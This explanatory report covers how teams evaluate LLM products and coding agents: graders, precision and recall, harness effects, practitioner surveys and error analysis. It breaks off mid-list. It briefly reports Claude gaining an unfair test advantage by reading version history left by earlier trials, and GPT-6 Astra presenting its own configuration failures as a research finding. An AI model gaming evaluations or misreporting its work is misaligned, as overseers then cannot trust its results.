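# Evaluating LLM applications in production and evaluating AI coding agents

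## What is an evaluation of an LLM application, and what is it for?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in response to text. An LLM application is a product that uses an LLM for part of its work, such as sorting messages, extracting figures from documents, searching, summarising or answering questions. A coding agent is an LLM application that changes software by reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. The output of LLM applications varies between attempts, and a small change in their instructions can alter it unexpectedly. Developers therefore rely on evaluations, or evals, which are repeatable tests that give a system an input and judge the result by a stated rule.

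Suppose a company runs two such systems. Its ticket sorter reads each support message and assigns it to a category. Its coding agent receives a bug report and a copy of the company's code repository, and has to produce a fix.

### The parts of an evaluation

A test case is one input together with its success criteria. OpenAI's developer guide gives three for a program that labels IT support tickets "Hardware", "Software" or "Other". The tickets are about a monitor that won't turn on, how to quit the text editor vim, and the best restaurants in Cleveland, and a person has written the correct label beside each. (OpenAI scheduled the hosted service used in the guide to close on 30 November 2026, but the same test can be run anywhere with a few lines of code.) For the coding agent, a test case consists of the bug report, the repository as it stood before the fix, and software tests that a correct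 fix must pass. People who test agents usually call this a task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt at a task passed.

A trial is one attempt at one test case, and a grader is whatever scores it. The trace is the full record of the attempt, including inputs, intermediate steps, tool calls and outputs. The ticket sorter's trace may hold little more than a prompt and a one-word answer, while a coding agent's can run to hundreds of steps. The outcome is the state of the world when the trial ends, which can differ from what the trace suggests. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For a coding agent, the outcome is the code it leaves behind, whether or not it says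 it has fixed the bug.

The word "harness" has two meanings here. An agent harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. It supplies the standing instructions, defines the tools, and trims the conversation when it gets too long. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is an agent harness. An evaluation harness runs the test cases, records the traces, and applies the graders. It also has to start every trial from a clean state. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history that earlier trials had left in the repository. The ticket sorter makes one call to a model, so it doesn't need an agent harness, but it still needs an evaluation harness.

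### Counting a classifier's errors

Suppose the company runs its sorter on ten tickets that its staff have already labelled. A confusion matrix sets the staff's labels against the sorter's:

| Staff's label | Sorter: Hardware | Sorter: Software | Sorter: Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Software | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

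The diagonal holds the correct answers, seven of ten, so the sorter's accuracy is 70%. That figure does not show where the mistakes lie. Take the Hardware category. The sorter put five tickets there, of which three belonged (true positives) and two did not (false positives). It missed one real hardware ticket (a false negative) and rightly kept the other four out (true negatives). Two ratios follow:

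- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive: 3 / (3 + 2) = 60%.
- Recall is the share of truly positive items that the system flagged: 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%.

For the Other category, the same matrix gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. The sorter is right whenever it uses that label, but it misses half the tickets that should have it. Which ratio matters more depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Precision matters more if a Hardware label sends a technician to someone's desk, since a wrong label wastes a visit, while recall matters more if hardware faults in the wrong queue wait for days.

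Many teams combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 67%. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 19 people who build LLM products, quotes a practitioner in content moderation who chose F1 as "the easiest way to have one number" for colleagues who did not need to know what it meant. But F1 doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common. A sorter with a precision of 75% and a recall of 60% gets the same score, although it misses more cases and wrongly flags fewer.

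Both ratios also depend on which cases the team collects. When Anthropic built evaluations for web search in its chat product, it included questions that require a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. If every question had required a search, a system that always searched would have scored perfectly.

### Three kinds of grader

A grader can be code, a model or a person, and Anthropic lists strengths and weaknesses for each. When the grader is a language model, practitioners call it an LLM judge.

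| Grader | In the two examples | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Compares the sorter's label with the staff's; runs the repository's tests on the agent's fix | Fast, cheap, reproducible, easy to debug | Rejects valid answers that its author did not expect; blind to nuance |
| Model | Rates the readability of the fix against written criteria | Copes with free-form output and works at scale | Verdicts can vary between runs; costs more than code; needs calibration against people |
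| Person | A support specialist rereads tickets; an engineer reviews the fix | Closest to an expert user's judgement; the reference for calibrating model graders | Slow and expensive; experts are scarce |

An exact comparison suits the ticket sorter because its instructions allow only three possible answers. For other tasks, grading by code can be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that random variation made some results impossible to reproduce exactly. The same model scored 95% after repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive agent harness. Because the harness changed too, the 53-point difference can't be attributed to bad grading alone,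 but the first score was clearly a poor measure of the model.

Anthropic advises grading with code where possible, with a model where necessary, and with people sparingly, to check the rest. A task can have several graders. For the coding agent, tests usually check whether the fix works, and an LLM judge rates code quality. The team decides whether a trial must satisfy every grader or only reach a combined threshold. Anthropic also warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate.

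### Evaluating a product and benchmarking a model

A benchmark is a shared set of test cases on which developers compare models. Van der Maden and colleagues separate this model-level evaluation from product-level evaluation, which covers the complete system in its context of use. In the ticket sorter, that system includes the prompt, the model, any retrieval step that looks up similar past tickets, and the code that reads the answer and routes the message. OpenAI calls tests that a team builds around one organisation's workflow or product "contextual evals". Some of the interviewed practitioners looked at public leaderboards to narrow their choice of model, but none ran a comprehensive benchmark suite to evaluate a live product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

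Results from the research group Epoch AI partly support that complaint. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the group's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models named in its title and four others on Epoch's tasks. None met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's own benchmark index. Testing models on its own tasks did,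 however, show Epoch some work it could hand over. It had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and it now partly automates that step.

A product can also get worse while its model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The API, which outside developers use to call the models directly, was unaffected, so a benchmark run through it would not have shown the decline.

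Researchers disagree about how much the agent harness matters in general. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, it often matters more than the choice among models of similar strength. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repository tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, while six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the standardised harness. Harnesses can differ far more in cost than in score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a case on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, in which the same model scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. The lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens, the units of text by which vendors charge.

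Most such comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) also reran the same combination unchanged, as a control. They tested seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same combination. On a larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. Some pairings showed larger gaps. With one model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, apparently because it did not continue responses that hit a length limit. With another, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

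These results count against the stronger claim, because the number of hard tasks solved ranged from 10 to 38 across the seven models but varied by no more than seven for any one model across all its harnesses and reruns. They do not refute it, because Zhang and colleagues restrict the claim to models of similar strength, and these seven differ widely. The harness can also matter more when resources are tight. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of text at a time and changed the harness so that it shortened old tool results and responded to repeated or stalled work. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. Popular harnesses therefore seem to differ little on average when resources are ample, but an unlucky pairing of model and harness or a tight limit can greatly reduce the number of tasks solved. A company can find out which applies to it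 by testing the exact combination it intends to deploy.

### The decisions an evaluation serves

The most routine decision is whether to release a change. Teams base it largely on offline evaluation, testing the change on stored cases before it reaches users. A regression suite holds test cases that the system already passes. Its pass rate should stay near 100%, and a drop suggests that the change broke something. A capability suite holds cases that the system often fails, so a rising score suggests improvement. Once the coding agent reliably fixes a type of bug it previously couldn't, those tasks belong in the regression suite. A capability suite that the system nearly always passes is no longer informative. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its own single-shot coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer tasks.

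A clean result applies only to the cases tested. One of the three Claude Code changes was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, saw no regression in the evaluations it ran, and released it on 16 April. During the investigation, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the instruction on 20 April. In the 4 March change, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort after its tests showed slightly weaker results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users noticed the weaker results and said they would rather wait. The tests had measured the trade-off between quality and speed, but not which of the two users preferred.

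Switching to a new model is a bigger change of the same kind. OpenAI's guide lists it among the times when evaluations matter most. Anthropic says that when a stronger model appears, teams without evaluations face weeks of testing, while teams that have them can upgrade in days. Both companies sell models and gain from quick upgrades, but the reasoning holds because the labelled tickets used to test the ticket sorter on the old model can also test it on the new one.

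Detecting a fault in a running product requires online evaluation, which measures the system on live traffic. It captures what users do, but it detects a problem only after the problem has reached them, and live tickets arrive without correct labels. The remaining Claude Code change shows why stored cases are not enough. From 26 March, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, but only in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. The bug passed code review, automated tests and staff use, and Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce what users were reporting. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

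Evaluations most often disappoint when teams use them to choose what to fix. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, and 17 had trouble turning results into improvements. A low score does not show whether the prompt, the retrieval step or the model is at fault, and these parts interact. One practitioner's team scored its product on groundedness, meaning whether answers are based on the customer's documents. She asked the team what they would do about a score of 0.5, and the best answer she got was that they would monitor for trends. Nobody answered when she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores.

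## How do teams with deployed products evaluate them today?

Teams mostly have people look at the output and decide whether it is good enough. Four surveys from 2024 to 2026 all found that human checking was more common than LLM judges. Each sampled a different group and none used a random sample, so they describe common habits better than exact proportions.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detail. It covers agents in general, meaning LLM systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as processing insurance claims or diagnosing outages. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams, 14 with a system in full production and six with one in a final pilot. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and kept the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so many of the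 percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

Of the 31 respondents, 23 (74%) selected "human-in-the-loop" evaluation, in which experts, operators or users check outputs for correctness. LLM judges followed at 52% and rule-based checks at 42%, and 39% combined a judge with human checking. Respondents could select several methods, so the result doesn't establish the abstract's claim that 74% of production agents depend primarily on human evaluation. With 31 answers, sampling error alone is about 15 percentage points either way.

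In the interviewed teams, experts help write test cases and judge responses during development. After release, they often make the final decision. For example, one team's agent recommends a response to an outage, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge paired it with human review. The judge rates its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence ones and a random sample of the rest.

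Most of these products leave time for such checking. Of 53 respondents, 66% could accept responses that took minutes or longer. Interviewees explained that their agents work in the background, often where staff are short, on tasks that would take a colleague far longer. In 15 of the 20 cases, the agent could work without a user waiting for it. The other five had to respond in real time. Two of those were voice products, which leave no time for a person to check each reply.

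### What the larger surveys add

Microsoft's developers reported a similar reliance on people. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 employees working on LLM features and then emailed a survey to 12,878. Fewer than 3% replied. Of the 332 responses, 182 went to the section on LLMs, in which 76.6% reported manual effort in evaluation and 36.3% a lack of proper or consistent evaluation mechanisms. (The interview study by van der Maden and colleagues misquotes both figures, giving the first as a share of teams' effort and the second as the share of teams that do have proper mechanisms.)

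About half of the Microsoft respondents had tried LLM judges. Interviewees called the judges "flaky" because similar responses could get different verdicts, and teams used them for a first pass before human review. Nahar and colleagues found teams asking a judge whether generated code was syntactically correct, which ordinary software can check exactly. Some teams also used judges because privacy rules kept developers from reading customers' conversations. About a quarter of respondents had tried having a model assess live use without revealing private data.

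Two later surveys are much larger. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* drew 1,340 responses in November and December 2025. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) presents a survey of about 1,050 people that the investment firm Amplify Partners and the software companies Notion and Vercel ran from mid-May to mid-June 2026.

| Survey | Who the percentages cover | Human checking | LLM judge |
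|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues, published October 2024 | Microsoft staff, at most 182 | 77% report manual effort | 51% have tried one |
| Pan and colleagues, July–October 2025 | 31 practitioners with agents in production or pilot | 74% | 52% |
| LangChain, November–December 2025 | Respondents whose organisations run evaluations | 60% | 53% |
| Yaron, May–June 2026 | Founders, engineers and product staff, about 1,050 | 61% | 41% |

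The surveys counted different things, so the table does not show a trend. The 74% includes people who approve an agent's actions in production. The 61% combines manual review with "vibe checks", which are quick, informal trials of a system. The samples are also skewed in different ways. LangChain sells evaluation software, so its respondents may be more interested in evaluation than most. About 68% of respondents to the 2026 survey worked at organisations with fewer than 100 people.

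In the 2026 survey, only 27% of respondents used a stored test set, 13% used public benchmarks, and 11% said they had no formal process. The largest share, 20%, named evaluation as the biggest challenge in their AI systems. Coordinating agents was only two points behind, according to Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*. In LangChain's survey, 22.8% of respondents with agents in production did not evaluate them at all, although 94% had some way to observe what their agents did. Many teams therefore record what their product does without testing it systematically.

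### Why many teams have no benchmark

Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no benchmark, which the researchers define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions and compare the results.

The teams gave practical reasons. Regulated fields have little public data to build on, and two teams had spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that sells communication agents adapts the tools and dialogue to each client, so a test set for one client would not suit the next. Teams also can't quickly tell whether some tasks succeeded. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals learns of a mistake when money is lost or a patient's approval is late. Coding agents are an exception, because developers can compile the code and run its tests within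 minutes.

Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with existing software or human work. One human resources agent replaced a mix of people and programs, so there was no single system to compare it with.

Five teams did build benchmarks. One had experts label cases from scratch, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as support tickets, logs and software tests. Teams in several fields arrived at much the same method. They wrote a small set of questions with trusted answers, collected real user interactions, and added to the set as experts reviewed those interactions. The company with the ticket sorter could start more easily than most, because its staff have already labelled past tickets.

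Teams with a test set still need to monitor the live product. At Microsoft, about half of the respondents saw a large disparity between their offline and online metrics. All the teams interviewed there use canary releases, in which a change goes to a small group first and reaches more users only if nothing goes wrong. In VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), half of 157 enterprises had shipped an agent that passed their internal evaluations and then failed a customer. One such release was enough for an enterprise to be counted, so the figure is not a failure rate.

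### From a poor result to a repair

As van der Maden and colleagues heard from 17 of their 19 interviewees, even a sound test can leave a team unsure what to improve. They call this the results-actionability gap. They held the interviews between February and May 2025 with people at organisations ranging from start-ups with fewer than five people to very large companies. Most of the interviewees built products on other companies' models. They described ten practices:

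| Kind of work | Practices, with the number of interviewees who described each |
|---|---|
| Running evaluations | Vibe checks (12), user feedback (17), expert evaluation (15), automated tests (13) |
| Designing evaluations | Turning broad aims into testable criteria (14), choosing metrics (14), turning one-off methods into reusable tools (11) |
| Organising the work | Agreeing on what to measure (13), documenting methods (6), arguing for time and money (10) |

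The study traces the gap to two causes. One is that feedback often describes an overall impression. When one team asked a young Black woman to test its chatbot, she found it patronising, which the developers had not noticed. They accepted the criticism but could not tell from it whether to change the instructions on tone, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation.

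The other cause is that a precise score may have many explanations. One designer described getting 4.6 out of ten and having no idea what had produced it. A data scientist said that finding out could require a separate set of tests. This is less of a problem for the ticket sorter. If it often confuses Hardware with Software, its developers can read the misplaced tickets and clarify the two definitions. The problem grows as answers become more open-ended and the system gains more parts.

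The way organisations handle late results makes the gap worse. The same data scientist said that colleagues who heard about a problem shortly before release shipped anyway and promised to deal with it later, but nobody then paid for the repair. Another interviewee said it was sometimes easier to start the whole product again.

Van der Maden and colleagues propose three strategies, which they draw from the more successful teams and from related work:

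- **Design the evaluation with the product.** The data scientist's team listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent, worked out the hazards that could lead to them, and wrote requirements to control those hazards. Each test belonged to a requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had broken.
- **Keep a record of what people notice.** One researcher wrote down what he liked and disliked in generated stories until he had a list of quality markers, then gave the list to a model as criteria. He found its scores less useful than the specific weak passages it picked out. Other teams asked experts to explain why an answer failed as well as marking it wrong.
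- **Change one thing at a time.** The team alters only the prompt, for example, measures the effect, and notes whether it kept the change.

There is little evidence that these strategies close the gap. The data scientist who praised the first strategy also described being stuck with known problems. A software engineer cited in the study for building evaluation tools early also asked how his team was supposed to use its results. The evidence for changing one thing at a time comes partly from a team that did not do so and often started over. This approach can also miss faults that appear only when two settings interact. The strategies are sensible ways to narrow the search for a cause, but the study did not measure whether teams that used them fixed more problems.

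### Is informal inspection a stage to outgrow?

Researchers and vendors disagree about what the widespread use of vibe checks means. One view is that teams inspect outputs by hand because they have not yet built anything better. Anthropic warns that teams without evaluations tend to find problems only in production, where fixing one failure creates others. Nahar and colleagues describe manual testing as laborious and inefficient, and report that some teams later regretted skipping automation to move quickly. One Microsoft manager said "you have to go through everything again" after any change of model or prompt.

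Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal inspection may be a necessary adaptation to LLMs, and that it deserves support rather than replacement. They note that developers build on general-purpose models they cannot retrain, so public benchmarks are a poor guide to their particular use. Outputs vary between runs, and reasonable users disagree about which are good. Familiar metrics may not reflect what users experience, and new evaluation tools can take more time to learn than they seem to save. A person trying the system may notice faults that no existing metric covers, and one interviewee called these vibe checks "irreplaceable".

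The surveys offer this view some support. Manual checking was still the most common method in 2026, after years of new tools. Pan and colleagues found it somewhat more common among deployed agents than in their full sample, which included prototypes and research systems. If teams simply outgrew manual checking as their products matured, it would probably be less common among deployed agents. But teams may keep checking manually because it is easy to start or because nobody has time to replace it. And in LangChain's survey, teams with agents in production were more likely to run evaluations than respondents as a whole. The figures also combine expert review against written criteria with developers' quick impressions, and only the use of quick impressions is in dispute.

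Much of the disagreement comes from treating two uses of inspection as one. Teams need to discover what can go wrong and to check that known faults have not returned. Inspection works well for discovering faults because the team does not yet know what to test for. It is poorly suited to checking for known faults, since a person would have to remember every earlier fault and look for each one again after every change.

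Several interviewees had already moved from the first task towards the second. A data scientist building tools for law enforcement began with manual prompts to learn what to look for, then generated a larger batch of responses under different settings for users to rate. A designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the results aloud, and scored each out of ten in a spreadsheet. She still described her judgement as based on vibes, but she could compare prompts. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) formally defines vibe-testing using 40 public comparisons of models from outside product teams, ranging from Reddit threads to video reviews.

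Like Anthropic, Van der Maden and colleagues want teams to make their informal methods more systematic. The two differ mainly over how far teams can take this. Some qualities, such as whether a fictional character sounds real, may always need a person's judgement, though that person can still follow written criteria and use the same inputs each time. Most of the 11 interviewees who had tried to build reusable methods said they had not got as far as they wanted. None of these studies compared the products of teams that formalised their checks with those of teams that did not.

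## How does a team find out where its product fails?

Error analysis turns informal inspection into a count of each type of failure. Someone reads a sample of traces, notes what went wrong in each, groups the notes by type of failure, and counts each group. The team then decides which failures to fix and which to test for permanently. Husain and Shankar (2025) describe these steps in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* and also teach them in a paid course. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) credits that course and recommends much the same method. The numbers in both guides are rules of thumb from practice, not experimental results.

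### From notes to failure types

The reader begins with open coding, which means writing free-form notes on each trace without a list of categories. OpenAI's example is an assistant for people looking for an apartment. One note records that it offered a tour at a time that wasn't available, and another that it sent a broken link to a floorplan.

Husain and Shankar's longer guide, *AI Evals* on hamel.dev, advises against writing detailed criteria before reading conversations. Reviewers with a checklist tend to overlook problems that aren't on it, and their idea of a good answer changes as they read. For example, a company may require its support agent to pass refund requests to a person, and realise only after reading several conversations how much this frustrates customers.

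The notes should cover anything that makes the product less useful, including faults outside the model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures that users of open-source models reported. The main problems were in the software environment, configuration and deployment, not in the models. Those users ran the models on their own systems, so a team that calls a vendor's model will probably see fewer such faults. The reader looks for causes later, since the team may decide not to fix every problem.

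The next step is axial coding, which groups the notes into failure types. OpenAI puts the unavailable tour time under "tour scheduling", along with a failure to cancel an old appointment, and the broken link under "formatting", along with a list of amenities that appeared as one block of text. A failure type is more useful if one change could plausibly fix everything in it. The "formatting" group is doubtful for that reason, because a new instruction might fix the list but someone has to repair the link. A language model can propose groups, but a person has to check them, because the model may combine crashes after login with slow logins under "login issues".

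Before counting, the reader labels every trace again using the final list, because that list did not exist when they wrote the first notes. *Error Analysis* (skills.sh, 2026), a set of instructions for AI agents, recommends this step.

### A worked example

Suppose the company extends its ticket sorter to answer messages too. The new system chooses a category, searches the company's help pages and writes a reply, and ordinary code then adds links. A support specialist reads 100 randomly chosen traces and finds 62 acceptable. The table groups the other 38 by the first thing that went wrong in each, using invented counts.

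| Failure type | Traces (invented) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search returned a wrong or outdated help page | 12 | Fix the search; keep a permanent test |
| Reply ignored the second of two questions | 9 | Change the prompt; add a test if the problem persists |
| Reply told the user to contact IT support | 6 | Add the missing instruction to the prompt; no test yet |
| Sorter chose the wrong category | 5 | Clarify the definitions; the labelled tickets already test this |
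| Code added a broken link | 4 | Repair the code; check links automatically |
| Reply promised a technician's visit that nobody had approved | 2 | Fix at once; keep a permanent test |

The team writes a permanent test for the rarest failure because even one false promise leaves someone waiting for a technician who never comes. The six replies that sent people to IT support need no test yet, because nobody had told the model that these people were already writing to IT support. The hamel.dev guide says many teams find failures like these, where the model doesn't follow a preference nobody wrote down, and recommends correcting the prompt before building a grader.

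Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring LLM applications, adds the option of monitoring a failure without fixing it or building a grader for it, which takes less work. A team that does build a grader can also use it to check the fix. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* describes using the same LLM judge to find a pattern of failures and then to confirm that the pattern is less common after the fix.

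The ranking depends on how finely the reader divides the failures. Search is the largest type here, but the three kinds of bad reply total 17 and would overtake it if counted as one type. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues more generally that published failure categories are labels chosen by researchers and only approximate the underlying faults. The company should therefore compare possible repairs by how many failures each would remove.

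### Choosing the traces and the readers

A random sample is the right baseline because it shows how common each failure is, but it can miss rare failures. If a fault affects 1% of messages, 100 random traces have a 37% chance of containing no example of it (0.99^100). Teams therefore add targeted samples, such as conversations that drew complaints, took unusually long or involved several retries. They can also use software to group similar traces and sample from each group.

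Every targeted method misses some failures. Complaints leave out the problems that users don't report, and a model trained to flag failures favours the kinds it was trained on. The hamel.dev guide therefore advises keeping some random traces in every batch. Only the random traces can show how often a failure occurs, because targeted samples deliberately include too many unusual cases. OpenAI suggests beginning with about 50 failing traces, which can quickly reveal the types of failure but not what share of all messages fail.

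Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies have one expert in the product's field, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, make the final decisions. One person gives consistent labels and avoids long arguments, but can miss problems that other users would notice. In an interview study by van der Maden and colleagues, a tester found a chatbot patronising, which its developers had missed. Husain and Shankar accept that a company serving several cultures may need more reviewers. These reviewers should label the same traces separately and measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. They should then clarify the rules that led them to disagree.

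They also warn against outsourcing the work, because contractors don't know the product and the team misses what it would learn by reading the traces itself. The warning doesn't apply to hiring outside experts to work with the team. AnkiHub, for example, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its systems for medical content.

Readers can stop when more traces no longer reveal new failure types or change the existing ones. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of about 100 varied traces. A person should annotate at least the first 30 without an AI agent's suggestions, which could bias their judgement. The agent can then suggest similar failures in the rest for the person to accept or reject. The teams Husain and Shankar have seen typically repeat the analysis every two to four weeks, and the two also recommend repeating it after an incident or a major change.

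Software can now do more of the searching for failures. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) used a language model to sort about 7,000 failures into a general list of error types for comparing models. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) tried an Anthropic tool on conversations from an apartment leasing assistant. It found problems with formatting, voice calls and transfers to staff, which was the best result he had seen from a tool in a single pass. But it asked him to choose a failure to test before he had read any conversations, so he couldn't tell whether its recommendation mattered. It then combined four different faults in one evaluator.

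### Inputs for a product that has no users yet

Before launch, a team can write synthetic inputs, run them through the whole system and analyse the traces in the same way. Asking a model only for test questions tends to produce many similar ones. Both guides recommend listing the ways real inputs differ and combining them. For the leasing assistant, OpenAI varies the channel (voice, chat or text), the purpose (such as booking a tour) and the kind of person asking. The hamel.dev guide suggests writing the first 20 combinations by hand. A model can then add more and, in a separate step, turn each into a message. OpenAI also suggests adding mistakes, slang or irrelevant details to make the inputs harder.

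*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) shows how much the method of generating test cases matters. In its experiment, a model moderated generated user comments under simulated policies. The model misjudged only 3% of typical comments, but 50% of those designed to make it fail and 64% of those aimed at unclear points in its instructions.

Synthetic inputs can't show how common a failure will be among real users. They can also miss the peculiarities of legal filings, medical records or languages with little written material, and a team without an expert may not notice. Husain and Shankar recommend comparing synthetic inputs with real messages as soon as any arrive.

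### Finding the first step that failed

Small error rates add up when a system works in steps. Suppose a system has five steps, each right 95% of the time, and no later step can repair an earlier mistake. If the errors are independent, the whole run succeeds 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. Errors often aren't independent, so the success rate could be anywhere from 75%, if no two steps ever fail on the same message, to 95%, if every step fails on the same difficult messages.

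Mistakes also spread. When the search returns an outdated page, the reply may faithfully repeat outdated advice, and a reader who sees only the reply may blame the model. This is why Husain and Shankar recommend recording the first failure in each trace. The invented counts from the worked example look like this when arranged by step:

| Step | Traces with no earlier failure | First failures | Success rate |
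|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a category | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Search the help pages | 95 | 12 | 87% |
| Write the reply | 83 | 17 | 80% |
| Add links | 66 | 4 | 94% |

Multiplying the unrounded success rates gives the overall 62%. The steps need not be independent for this to work, because each rate covers only traces in which every earlier step succeeded. But recording only the first failure hides later ones. If the last two steps would fail as often on the 12 traces with a bad search as they do on the others, a perfect search would make only about nine of the 12 succeed.

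Agents may take their steps in a different order each time. The hamel.dev guide suggests counting failed runs in a table whose rows give the last step that succeeded and whose columns give the first that failed. In its example, 12 runs failed between writing a database query and running it, and only two between choosing a tool and planning a calendar action. A team should also check how many runs reached each step, since a step that runs more often has more chances to fail.

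Totals alone rarely explain why a coding agent fails. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) found from efficiency figures that agents got stuck in long, unproductive loops, but identified the causes only through reading and categorizing the traces by hand.

When a fault appears in a long conversation, it helps to reproduce it in the simplest way possible. If a shopping assistant gives the wrong return policy in its fourth reply, the developer can ask the same question on its own. If the answer is still wrong, the earlier conversation was not the cause. If the answer is right, the developer can replay the real conversation up to that point and test only the next reply.

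#### Testing retrieval apart from the answer

Many products look up documents and pass them to a model, which writes an answer from them. A team can test the search separately with a set of questions, each paired with the documents that answer it. The usual measures are recall and precision among the first few results. If two help pages answer a question and the first five results include one of them, recall is 50% and precision is 20%.

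The hamel.dev guide suggests building such a set without hand labelling, by taking facts from existing documents and having a model write questions that those facts answer. These questions may reuse the documents' wording, which makes the search look better than it would with real users' questions.

The team can then give the model the right documents and check whether its reply is accurate and answers the question. If the reply improves, the problem was in the search. If it is still wrong, the team has to work on the prompt or the model.

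Testing steps separately can also miss failures. In *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis, part 2*, Andrew Ng describes workflows in which every step performs well but the whole does worse than a person would. Ng suggests the fixed sequence may be too rigid, and that a capable model might do better if it could choose its own steps.

### Turning failures into test cases

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple test cases drawn from real failures. Bug reports and the support queue are good sources of these. A small set can detect the effects of early changes to a product because they are often large, but a mature product may need many more cases. In the worked example, the 38 failing traces would be enough to begin.

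Each case needs a criterion that leaves little room for disagreement. "The reply answers both questions and does not promise a visit" is easier to judge than "the reply should be helpful." The instructions must also include everything the grader checks. In an example from Anthropic, an agent is told to write a script but not where to save it, and the tests look for the script in one particular place. An agent could write a good script and still fail. To catch such faults, Anthropic advises writing a reference solution that passes every grader. It adds that when a leading model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is more often broken than too hard.

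The set also has to be balanced. Anthropic used its web search evaluation, with its questions about the weather and the founder of Apple, to stop Claude from searching unnecessarily without discouraging useful research. Finding that balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the evaluation, and Anthropic still adds cases as new problems appear. The support company also needs test cases where staff have approved a visit and the reply should confirm it. Otherwise, a system could pass by never mentioning visits.

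Anthropic recommends writing tests before a feature exists, partly because two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in unusual cases. Writing the tests forces them to settle the difference. Husain and Shankar's guide on hamel.dev generally advises against writing tests first because nobody can predict all the ways an LLM will fail, so teams waste effort on imagined faults. The guide allows an exception for precise rules, such as never mentioning competitors. Early tests can check behaviour a team already knows it wants, but they won't reveal failures that nobody expected. They suit a bug fix with a known correct behaviour, while a team whose system writes open-ended replies needs to read more of its output first.

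### Growing the tests and the prompt together

Lee and Kahng argue that teams should develop their test cases and prompts together. For their study, which first appeared in October 2025, they interviewed five practitioners, who changed prompts constantly but seldom measured the effect. In one team, three developers would spend an hour or two trying about 100 queries, then settle on the prompt if the results looked good. Another team could do a formal human review only about once a month.

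The researchers built a tool that works in a loop:

1. It generates inputs that the current prompt may handle badly, and the user marks the wrong responses.
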